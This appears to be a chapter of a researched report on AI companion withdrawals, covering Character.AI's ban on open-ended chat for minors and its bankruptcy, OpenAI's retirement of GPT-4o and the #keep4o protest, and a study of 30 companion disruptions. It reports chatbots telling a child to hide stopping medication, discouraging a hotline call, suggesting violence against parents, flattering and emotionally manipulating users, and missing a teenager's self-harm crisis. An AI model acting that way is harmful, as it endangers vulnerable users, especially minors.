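In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had killed himself earlier that year after months of intimate conversations with its characters. Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that her outlet, Futurism, then found many characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a reporter from contacting a suicide hotline. Two Texas families also sued, alleging that a chatbot had told a young user to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

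At first the company tried to make chat safer for minors without ending it. It introduced parental controls, stricter filters and a separate model for users under 18.

Legal pressure on Character.AI grew in the summer of 2025. In August, PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that the Texas attorney general was investigating whether the company had misled children in its marketing, and that California was considering a law on companion chatbots. In September, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, about their chatbots' effects on children.

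That same month, the campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) published the results of tests using accounts set up as children's. It logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health. In one, a chatbot told a supposed child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents.

### From two hours a day to none

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower the limit as the deadline approached. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company cited regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in these chats.

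To enforce the ban, the company built its own model to estimate users' ages from their activity on the site and from information such as the email address on their account. According to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, the model also used the type of character a person chose to talk to. The company added age checks by outside firms, including Persona, which asks people to upload a government ID.

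Minors kept their accounts and could still reread old chats and make images. Character.AI also gave them Stories, in which they choose characters and a genre, then make decisions in a structured plot. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* compared Stories to a choose-your-own-adventure book and reported that safety advocates were not convinced.

Dr. Web's *Teens weinen tagelang um ihre KI-Freunde*, a German summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the last days of open-ended chat for minors. Teenagers received warnings and could download their chats and say goodbye. The heaviest users got a longer transition, with an hour of access a day. The app announced the countdown with a blond elf, which users named the "Elf of Doom".

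The phase-out may have taken longer than the company announced. In a sworn statement to a bankruptcy court in October 2026, its chief executive said the company had spent "several months" restricting minors' access before eliminating it.

### Who objected and who approved

Some teenagers grieved much as Replika's users had. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes Olga Lopez, who was 13: "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable.

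Others lost something closer to a hobby. The Business Standard article describes research in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat platform. The researchers spent more than eight months there and analyzed 2,236 posts by people aged 13 to 17. They found that 59% of these users had created characters. Some wrote about "comfort bots", such as a familiar book character who was kind to them when they had their period. One teenager had written a three-book saga by talking with characters. The researchers argue that the ban stopped creative uses like these along with harmful ones. The posts date from July 2024 to March 2025 and come from a community of enthusiasts, so they show what some teenagers stood to lose but not how most reacted.

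On Reddit, Dupré found teenagers who blamed the developers, one another or worried parents, and some who welcomed the ban. One called the app "a drug" and wrote that they had tried to quit and couldn't. Another had spent up to 13 hours a day on it, believed it had stunted their social skills, and still felt they needed it. People can want to use a product on a given day and also want someone to take it away, and a developer that measures only how often they return will miss the second wish. Forum posts can't show how common such mixed feelings were, and nobody confirmed the posters' ages.

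Many adults on the forum had long accused children of making the site worse and liked the idea of a site without them, but they disliked having to prove their own age. One 20-year-old had no objection to the ban but would leave rather than risk identity theft "for a replaceable app". Dr. Web mentions a 34-year-old user who approved of the ban because he could not stop chatting himself, even though he no longer enjoyed it.

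Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the decision but that the planned age checks raised questions. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, told Nolan that the decision was a "good first step". She also criticized the company for ignoring how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become dependent, and for keeping the features that fostered dependence in users of any age.

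### How well the age check worked

No reliable figures show how many minors got past the age check or how many moved to another chatbot. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, alleging that the new policy was not a complete ban and that the service lacked effective age verification to keep out children under 13.

The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that OpenAI's age-detection system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that error rate, about one in eight minors on Character.AI would have kept open-ended chat. Character.AI's real rate could be higher or lower, since its system used different signals and some users had a strong reason to fool it. A stricter system would catch more minors but would also ask more adults for an ID, and some of them would leave.

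### What happened to users and revenue

When the ban began, Character.AI's website had about 184 million visits a month, according to Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, who used estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. The other usage figures come from different dates and perhaps different methods:

| When reported | Monthly users | Average time per day |
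|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 20 million | 80 minutes |
| March 2026 | Almost 20 million | Not given |
| October 2026 | About 12 million | 120 minutes |

The company itself claimed the March figure in an interview with the news agency AFP, published in ABC Color's *Character.AI* (2026). The October figures come from the sworn statement by its new chief executive, Colin Adams. Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that Adams does not specify whether those figures date from before or after the ban.

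If the figures are comparable, Character.AI lost 40% of its users, and most of the loss came after March, when the ban was already several months old. The ban therefore can't easily explain the whole decline. Koebler (2026) writes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company had also made its product worse to save money, which could have driven adults away.

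The rise in average time is consistent with heavier users being more likely to stay. If no one's habits changed, the eight million people who left would have averaged only 20 minutes a day, so the company would have lost mostly light users. But part or all of the increase could come from a difference in measurement if the 120-minute average counts only people who were active on a given day and the earlier average does not.

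Character.AI's monthly subscription revenue grew from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising, which the company launched in mid-2025, grew from $0.5 million in July of that year to $2.5 million in August 2026. Total monthly revenue peaked that month at $5.3 million, about nine months after minors lost open-ended chat. This suggests that any revenue lost to the ban was small enough for other income to replace, though the new advertising business and extra marketing may have hidden a loss.

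Character.AI nevertheless filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. According to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*, it spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August. That is about $7 million a month, more than its revenue in its best month. Koebler reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal costs.

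CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that in early 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

On December 2 the company named Smirks and Pangs, a new firm backed by a venture fund, as the buyer of its app. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that state attorneys general opposed the sale of user data, including children's chats. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that adults would keep their characters and chat histories, but that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This would restrict teenagers more than in 2025, when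 they kept their accounts. The sale still needed a judge's approval, and *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the attorneys general had asked for another week before the hearing.

### Why the removal held

Legal liability is the most convincing reason Character.AI did not restore open-ended chat to minors. Doing so would have recreated the situation that the families and states were suing over, and any further death could have led to another lawsuit. Italy's order against Luka, the developer of Replika, was mainly about minors, so Luka could bring back role-play for adults and still claim to be dealing with the regulator's main concern. Character.AI could not make the same compromise, because the users who wanted the feature back were the minors whom the families and states were suing to protect.

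Liability alone doesn't explain the timing, since the company kept chat open to minors for a year after Garcia sued. Its business had also changed by October 2025. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive that summer, told AFP in an interview published by ABC Color that making money had not been a goal before he arrived and that each additional user was "quite expensive" to serve. A company that wants growth regardless of expense has reason to keep teenagers who pay nothing and chat for hours, but they may be a burden to one trying to cover its computing costs. Anand said the ban was not "a very hard decision".

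Replika was in the opposite position, because many of its paying subscribers wanted the removed behavior. The contrast fits the prediction that developers back down when revenue is at stake, if minors brought Character.AI little revenue. But the company has not published user spending or computing costs by age. If teenagers watched many advertisements or persuaded their parents to subscribe, they may have been worth more to the company than assumed here.

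Minors were also badly placed to protest. ChatGPT's users could argue that a company should treat adults like adults, but a 14-year-old couldn't make that argument, and a post about crying for days over a chatbot gave the ban's supporters further evidence of dependence. Teenagers couldn't count on adult users for support either, because many were glad to see them go. Parents paid for many of the teenagers' subscriptions and could have complained on their behalf, but they had their own reasons to approve of the ban.

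The four weeks' notice probably mattered less. It gave users time to save their chats and may have spared the company some of the anger that Luka and OpenAI caused by acting without warning. But OpenAI gave similar notice before retiring Standard Voice Mode and still reversed the decision, so notice does not ensure that a removal lasts. Stories does not explain the outcome any better. It kept the characters but removed the free conversation that both the comfort bots and the sagas depended on, and no published figures show how many teenagers used it.

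### Removing the users along with the behavior

Luka and OpenAI removed a behavior from users who stayed and complained, but Character.AI also removed most of the conversations of the users who wanted it. Its policy cut these users out of its chat data, so their preferences largely disappeared from its measurements within weeks, rather than gradually as users drifted away, as in the earlier invented example.

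From then on, the company's age check would help determine which users tested a new chat model. A test would cover adults and any minors the check had missed. It would leave out adults who had quit rather than show an ID, and perhaps some whom the system had mistaken for teenagers because of the characters they liked.

In March 2026, more than three months after the ban, Anand told AFP that fewer than 10% of users treated Character.AI as a companion and that most came for fiction, storytelling, tutoring and coaching. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show how minors had used the service.

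The ban is also poor evidence about training lock-in. Adults kept open-ended chat, and if the company trained later models on their conversations, those models could have become either more or less like companions. Jain's objection that the features which foster dependence remained available to adults would apply in either case.

### Other companies' limits

Meta made a similar decision in January 2026. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that the company closed its AI characters to teenagers worldwide until it had a revised version with more parental controls. The block covered users who had given a teenager's birth date and users who said they were adults but whom Meta's software classified as minors. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant. Meta risked much less than Character.AI, which closed its main product to minors, because characters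 were a small part of what Meta offered teenagers.

OpenAI limited certain behaviors for minors but left chat open to them. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) describes this version as having stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats. The Decoder's report on OpenAI's age checks puts ChatGPT's underage users at 100 million a week. With that many, OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to avoid banning them, although ChatGPT's use for schoolwork is also a reason to keep it available.

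In China, rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the date approached. When rules cover a whole market, a company has less reason to fear that users will leave for a domestic rival that kept the feature, and it cannot win them back by relenting. Character.AI's ban applied only to its own service, so American teenagers could look for another chatbot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care to replace voluntary commitments. Character.AI's prospective owner has voluntarily committed to maintain "high safety and privacy standards", which is much vaguer than a promise to keep open-ended chat closed to minors.

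## GPT-4o is retired and the protest continues, September 2025 to late 2026

After OpenAI returned GPT-4o to ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, subscribers who selected it sometimes got answers from a different model. On September 2, OpenAI announced a "real-time router" that could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. On September 27, after users complained, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional. Wu gives both dates.

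Routing replaced GPT-4o in the conversations where attached users most wanted it, but not in practical ones such as planning a menu. This dispute therefore comes closer than the August dispute to isolating emotional use, although a novelist writing a dark scene could presumably trigger the router too.

Wu found 5,746 posts that demanded an end to interventions such as routing, stricter safety filters and changes to ChatGPT's configuration. Of these, 39% also complained that GPT-4o had no equivalent and 30% praised its style or answers. Only 15% appealed to users' rights and 12% to trust or the relationship. Judging by their posts, these users mostly objected that the substitute was worse.

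Users often had to guess what OpenAI had done. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) quotes a paying user who said ChatGPT flagged even conversations about Airbnb with GPT-4o selected, but never with o3 or GPT-4.1. The user concluded that OpenAI had heavily restricted GPT-4o. That may be right, but the router could also have been responsible.

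### Four endings for one name

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages, because it offered several versions under that name. Developers who use the API usually pick a snapshot, a frozen version labeled with a date. They could also pick chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the version in ChatGPT. The dates below come from OpenAI's January notice (2026), its *Deprecations* list, and the fall update of that list.

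| Version | Notice given | End date | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| May 2024 snapshot in the API | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 days |
| August and November 2024 snapshots in the API | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |

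Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, chatbots set up with a customer's own instructions, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Voice mode and image generation, which run on related but separate models, did not change.

Consumers got the shortest notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. A business that has to rewrite software arguably needs more notice than a consumer, but two weeks may still be too short for someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

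The retirement of chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on February 17 received less attention than GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, but it ended the most obvious way to keep using the same version. Someone who moved a companion from ChatGPT to the API got only four more days with it. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot, but according to Wu, it still had not done so by August 2026, and the newest snapshot was from November 2024. Individual subscribers and developers could therefore no longer get the GPT-4o that people had talked to for most of 2025.

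VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI considered the model a legacy system with relatively low API use. An OpenAI spokesperson stressed that the company had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI announced that removal about ten weeks later.

The last two snapshots also seem to be getting less notice than OpenAI's policy requires. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. These snapshots look like generally available models but are getting three months, and OpenAI has not publicly cited either reason. On October 30, someone complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". By mid-November the thread had 200 views and no replies. By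 then OpenAI had also removed the May 2024 snapshot from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with it having shut down on schedule.

### What the 0.1% figure counts

In its January notice, OpenAI said that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. The company did not say how many people that was, or whether "users" meant everyone who had opened ChatGPT that day, that week or ever.

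Fortune (2026) took 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. Press estimates of 800,000 come from applying the same percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI counted the people who chose GPT-4o on a given day, so it makes more sense to apply the percentage to daily users, and 800,000 is probably too high.

But 100,000 is probably too low. Everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week uses it on at least one day, so 800 million weekly users imply an average of at least 114 million daily users. If the typical weekly user opened ChatGPT on three days, there would be about 340 million daily users, and 0.1% of that is 340,000 people. In either case, more people would have used GPT-4o at least once in a week or a month than on a single day.

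The percentage is also out of all users, including free users, who could not choose GPT-4o after losing access to it in August. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. A petition from February 2026 raised this objection and also complained that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 for months, so they had to switch back by hand.

These objections weaken the figure as a measure of how many people would have liked GPT-4o if OpenAI had offered it on equal terms. They matter less for measuring how many felt strongly about it, because people who badly wanted GPT-4o would pay and change a setting. Altman had said in August that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep the old models, so the company was applying a test it had announced. It also controlled the conditions of that test, because every new user and everyone who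 never opened the menu started on a newer model.

The people who still chose GPT-4o each day in January were an extreme case of selection by retention, because they had paid for it and kept choosing it for nearly six months after OpenAI changed the default. Their devotion is very weak evidence of what ChatGPT's other users wanted.

### What the protesters asked for

Wu's study, the largest of the protest, covers 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu excluded replies, reposts and quotes, and judged 57,419 of the posts clear enough to classify. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, at a higher level than when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Fewer people were using the model by then, so the number of posts was a poor measure of how many people the decision affected.

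Besides the relationship, the answers, users' rights and the lack of an equivalent, a quarter of the posts that gave a reason appealed to wider public values, such as accessibility or the place of human–AI relationships in society. About 11% mentioned personalized help or a shared history with GPT-4o. Of the main reasons, rights were the most likely to appear alone, in about a third of the posts that cited them. Some people evidently thought the decision was illegitimate but did not say they had lost anything dear to them.

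Nearly half of the posts, 27,560, also demanded something specific:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Keep or restore access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changing its behavior through routing, filters and similar means | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop portraying its users as addicted, deluded or fake | 13% |
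| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| Provide a fair transition or an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |
| Pay compensation or offer other redress | 1% |

*Posts could contain more than one demand.*

About 16,000 posts made other demands without asking for access to GPT-4o, while 5,132 asked only for access. Wu takes this as a sign that the movement was about more than preferring an old model. But the coding rules exaggerate the difference, because a hashtag alone could not count as a demand. A post that criticized OpenAI and ended with "#keep4o" was coded as not asking to keep GPT-4o.

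Only 1,331 posts, or 2.3%, were mainly about alternatives, such as another company's chatbot or the API. Wu concludes that people were questioning whether anything could replace GPT-4o rather than working out how to move. This fits Hirschman's expectation that customers without a good substitute will stay and protest. But each post got only one main theme, so a complaint about OpenAI that mentioned a new chatbot in passing would not be counted. Like Lai's sample, the hashtag sample probably also left out people who had moved and were content.

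Wu, an independent researcher, classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a small relative of the model in dispute. The reliability tests so far cover only the reasons people gave, in a sample of 200 posts. Nobody has yet tested the themes or demands, including the 2.3% figure. Wu measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among five language models was 0.64 to 0.76 on the six main reasons, and a human coder's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. This is good enough to show that several kinds of reason were common, but not to rank reasons that are a few points apart.

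### Whether the newer models had lost their empathy

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tests this by putting GPT-4o, o4-mini (a smaller reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini through the same emotional conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, eight about mental health and six about companionship. One user was grieving, another was trying to start a romance with the chatbot, and a third was a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Each model went through every script five times, for a total of 210 conversations and 2,100 answers. A separate language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Three of them matter most here:

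| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

*The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were really alike.*

The models hardly differed in empathy. The newer ones were better at recognizing that someone was in danger but more likely to give advice that the psychologist's scoring rules reserve for professionals. The largest gaps appeared partway through conversations. When the 17-year-old described self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis recognition in its second and third answers, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8.

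This is useful evidence against the claim that newer models stopped acknowledging people's feelings, but much weaker evidence that those models adequately replaced GPT-4o. In January users were complaining mostly about GPT-5.2, which the researchers did not test. The researchers also used the API with their own short system prompt, so the GPT-4o they tested had no memory of a user's past year. A ten-message script can't reproduce a long relationship, and the empathy score does not measure humor or rhythm, which may be what people missed.

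The scoring comes from a product sold by the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked it against human clinicians. Every model averaged close to 9 out of 10, so the scoring may also be too lenient to pick up differences that users would notice. A blind comparison in which people chatted with both models for several weeks would be a better test.

GPT-4o's empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's. The researchers suggest that this unevenness won people over, because people tend to remember the best moments of an experience rather than the average. But o4-mini's scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned for it. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which is plausible, but they didn't test the idea on users.

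A simpler explanation for both the scores and the complaints is that a model quicker to recognize a crisis may also suspect one where there is none. The newspaper Mint quotes a Reddit user who found GPT-5.2 "patronising" and said it was always trying to de-escalate. Fortune reports that users blamed the guardrails OpenAI had added to detect health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. If this explanation is right, part of what users called coldness was a safety measure that worked as intended for some people and misfired for others.

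### From keeping access to asking for the weights

As OpenAI held to its decision, the campaign asked for less. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article about the campaign eight months after the retirement, describes its successive requests. On February 2, supporters started a petition asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under a license for non-commercial research. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run GPT-4o without OpenAI.

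On February 28, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with hundreds of paper cranes and messages about how GPT-4o had helped its users. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version, which the API no longer offered, or at least to promise not to delete them. On October 7, a longtime supporter proposed a general policy of releasing retired models' weights as an archive. He did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI had not responded by October 11.

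Support for these requests was uneven. By that date the campaign's main petition, to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, had 23,930 signatures, while the February petition for the weights had 472. The main petition opened in April 2025, before the first removal, so its total does not measure how many people objected to the retirement. Most people also cannot run a model of this size privately, and many signers may have wanted to use GPT-4o in ChatGPT again rather than have its weights.

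Releasing the weights would end OpenAI's serving costs and give users a version that no company could change or withdraw. But OpenAI could not take the weights back, and nobody could require the people running GPT-4o to add crisis detection. The coalition argued that release would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in 2024. Those ratings do not address emotional dependence, the risk at issue here. The coalition's fallback request, that OpenAI keep the model rather than delete it, avoids this problem and would cost OpenAI little more than storage.

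### Whether OpenAI should defer to attached users

Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits, filed together in November, alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. The allegations describe the main worry about the model, that it validated whatever people told it, including beliefs and plans that endangered them. On this view, a company should give little weight to attached users' wish to keep a product, because the product helped create the wish. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who went further and warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the protest part of the evidence against GPT-4o.

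Defenders can reply that this reasoning would discredit any users who value something. Patients also protest when a good doctor leaves. If praise for GPT-4o counts as a symptom, nothing its users say could count in its favor, however much it had helped them. Evidence that the attachment is harmful has to come from outside the protest, such as from what happened to people's health, work and friendships.

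The defenders also point to benefits. Mint quotes a Reddit user who credited GPT-4o with a "renewed will to live". 凤凰网 cites Forbes reporting that some autistic people used it to sort out their emotions and put them into words. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that Altman found it "heartbreaking" that some users said nobody had ever supported them before. The defenders argue that adults who know they are talking to a program can decide for themselves whether that support is worth having.

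Skeptics can reasonably reply that testimonials come from users who are well enough to write them and still like the product, while anyone GPT-4o seriously harmed is unlikely to join a campaign to save it. They can also argue that consent is weaker when users can't see the risk, as in the self-harm script, where a teenager in distress is in no position to notice that the chatbot has missed the danger. The lawsuits, too, are a selected sample, drawn from the worst outcomes among hundreds of millions of users, so neither they nor the testimonials show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed people.

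Users also complained of stigma, and they have a stronger case here, because a company can conclude that a product is unsafe without mocking the people who depend on it. Wu found 3,563 posts that objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded, or to the dismissal of their posts as spam. OpenAI had given them some cause. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff, known online as roon, wrote in a post he later deleted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

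GPT-4o's failure to recognize crises is a better argument against it than users' attachment to it, because the argument holds whether or not loving a chatbot is unhealthy. But this failure supports routing dangerous conversations to a safer model more directly than it supports retiring GPT-4o for everyone. OpenAI was already routing such conversations, and many protesters opposed that too. OpenAI might have met some of their objections by telling users when it switched models and not switching over ordinary sadness, though probably not the objections of people who most wanted GPT-4o when they felt worst.

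If attachment is a hazard, it is also a reason to withdraw the model slowly, since a sudden loss is hardest on the most dependent users. Fifteen days' notice is hard to defend on those grounds. OpenAI also did not treat GPT-4o as an urgent danger. It did not cite safety in its January notice, and it kept selling older snapshots to developers for months after the retirement.

### Why OpenAI reversed in August but not in February

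In its January notice, OpenAI said it had reversed course in August because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI saw no further need for GPT-4o now that these improvements were in place and most people were using GPT-5.2.

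This account leaves out how much the opposition had shrunk. In August, people who missed GPT-4o complained alongside others angry about the broken router, the message limits and the loss of o3. By February, OpenAI had addressed most of those other complaints, leaving GPT-4o's defenders largely on their own. OpenAI had also given warning this time, which removed the simplest objection to its conduct. At least seven of the lawsuits had been filed since the reversal, so keeping GPT-4o carried a legal risk that had been less apparent in August. OpenAI has not said whether this influenced the decision.

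The money at stake was probably small for OpenAI. If all of GPT-4o's daily users had paid $20 a month and then canceled, OpenAI would have lost about $27 million a year if there were 114,000 of them, or $192 million if there were 800,000. Even the lower amount is more than the roughly $17.5 million that all of Replika's subscribers might have paid Luka in 2023. A company with 800 million weekly users could afford a loss that could have ruined Luka. This fits the prediction that a developer gives way when the people who want a behavior supply a large share of its revenue.

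Legacy access made the retirement easier. It let the most determined users keep GPT-4o for six months while newcomers and everyone else got used to other models. In August OpenAI could not be sure how many people would insist on GPT-4o, but by January it knew the number was small. Luka's cutoff for old accounts would have had a similar effect over time, but OpenAI set an end date instead of waiting for the group to disappear.

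Feedback from GPT-4o's users affected later models, as training lock-in would partly predict. But OpenAI put much of the warmth into optional settings and made the default more cautious in emotional conversations. Judging by the complaints about GPT-5.2, the people who stayed for GPT-4o did not get OpenAI to fully restore its behavior in later models.

No public figures show how many of the protesting users left. Mint and 凤凰网 report threats to cancel and screenshots of canceled subscriptions, but the screenshots don't show whether those people later resubscribed. Staying took no effort, since OpenAI automatically moved old conversations to its current models. Comparing cancellation rates for GPT-4o's daily users in the months after February 13 with those for similar subscribers who had already switched would show how many people carried out their threats. OpenAI has this information but has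 not published it.

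## Thirty disruptions compared, and what softens them

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users six months of legacy access and 15 days' notice, and many still protested. Nobody can know how they would have reacted without the access or the notice. In a September 2026 study, Do and colleagues compared 30 disruptions that differed in what the company changed, how it announced the change and what help it offered.

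### What the companies changed

To find events, the team searched Google Play for AI companions and other apps that people could use as companions, and kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. They then searched the web and the news for each app's name with words such as "retire", "ban" and "remove", and searched separately for services that had already closed. The 30 events came from 19 platforms. Sixteen were dedicated companions, and the others were ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's assistant Pi.

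| What happened | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model disappeared | 11 | Soulmate closed |
| Users got less time, fewer messages or less stored history | 7 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of a chat |
| The company narrowed what users could say or receive | 5 | ChatGPT sent sensitive messages to another model |
| The underlying model changed | 4 | OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025 |
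| Users lost one way of reaching the companion | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika stopped erotic role-play |

Fifteen of the events involved safety or outside rules, eleven involved money or the company's organization, and five involved ordinary product development (one event had two reasons). The outside rules did not always come from governments. Character.AI deleted some characters because of copyright claims, and Janitor AI lost access to a model because of its supplier's terms. In such cases a developer may be unable to give in to its users, however many threaten to leave.

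The list is also broader than removals of something users wanted, since it includes the flattering update of April 2025.

Do and colleagues then rated each event as high or low on four risks, using only what someone could know before the change took effect:

- Relational discontinuity, meaning that the change removed or severely restricted something users relied on to keep up the relationship (22 events rated high).
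- Population vulnerability, meaning that it directly affected children or people with health problems, for example (9 events).
- Communication deficit, meaning that users got no adequate explanation beforehand (20 events).
- Transition-support deficit, meaning that the company offered no practical help, such as legacy access, a refund or a way to export chats (22 events).

Two researchers rated the events separately and agreed well, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.83. But a yes-or-no rating doesn't distinguish a week's notice from two months' notice.

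### Two weeks of distress on Reddit

Nineteen of the events had a clear start date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyze. For these, Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used programs trained on forums such as r/anxiety and r/SuicideWatch to label each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thinking. They also used a word list to score how positive and how emotionally intense the grief-related language was.

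They analyzed the results as an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the days before an event, extends it past the event and measures how far the later days depart from it. In simplified form:

expected level on day t = baseline + trend × t + background + jump + drift × t

The jump and drift apply only from day 0, the day of the event. The jump is the immediate change, and the drift shows whether the gap then widens or closes. The background term allows for whatever else was upsetting people that week, using three forums that the events did not directly affect (r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa). The researchers estimated all 19 events together, so that events with similar risks informed one another's estimates and a single noisy forum counted for less.

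| Comparison | Type of language | Change in odds at the start | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an average event | Anxiety | +10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| | Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| | Stress | +5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| High relational discontinuity, compared with low | Suicidal expression | +45.6% | 10.2% to 90.9% |
| | Loneliness | +35.2% | 2.7% to 77.4% |
| | Stress | +12.3% | −1.3% to 28.0% |
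| | Depression | +9.7% | −0.6% to 20.5% |
| No transition support, compared with some | Loneliness | +49.2% | 7.2% to 108.0% |
| | Depression | +7.7% | −3.2% to 19.2% |

*The intervals are converted from the study's log-odds.*

The emotional intensity of grief language also rose by 0.23 of its usual standard deviation (interval about −0.13 to 0.58) after an average event.

The percentages describe odds, so they make the effects sound larger than they are. If 1 in 100 posts showed signs of suicidal thinking before an average event, about 1.1 in 100 would show them afterwards. In communities of this size, that could still be a lot of people.

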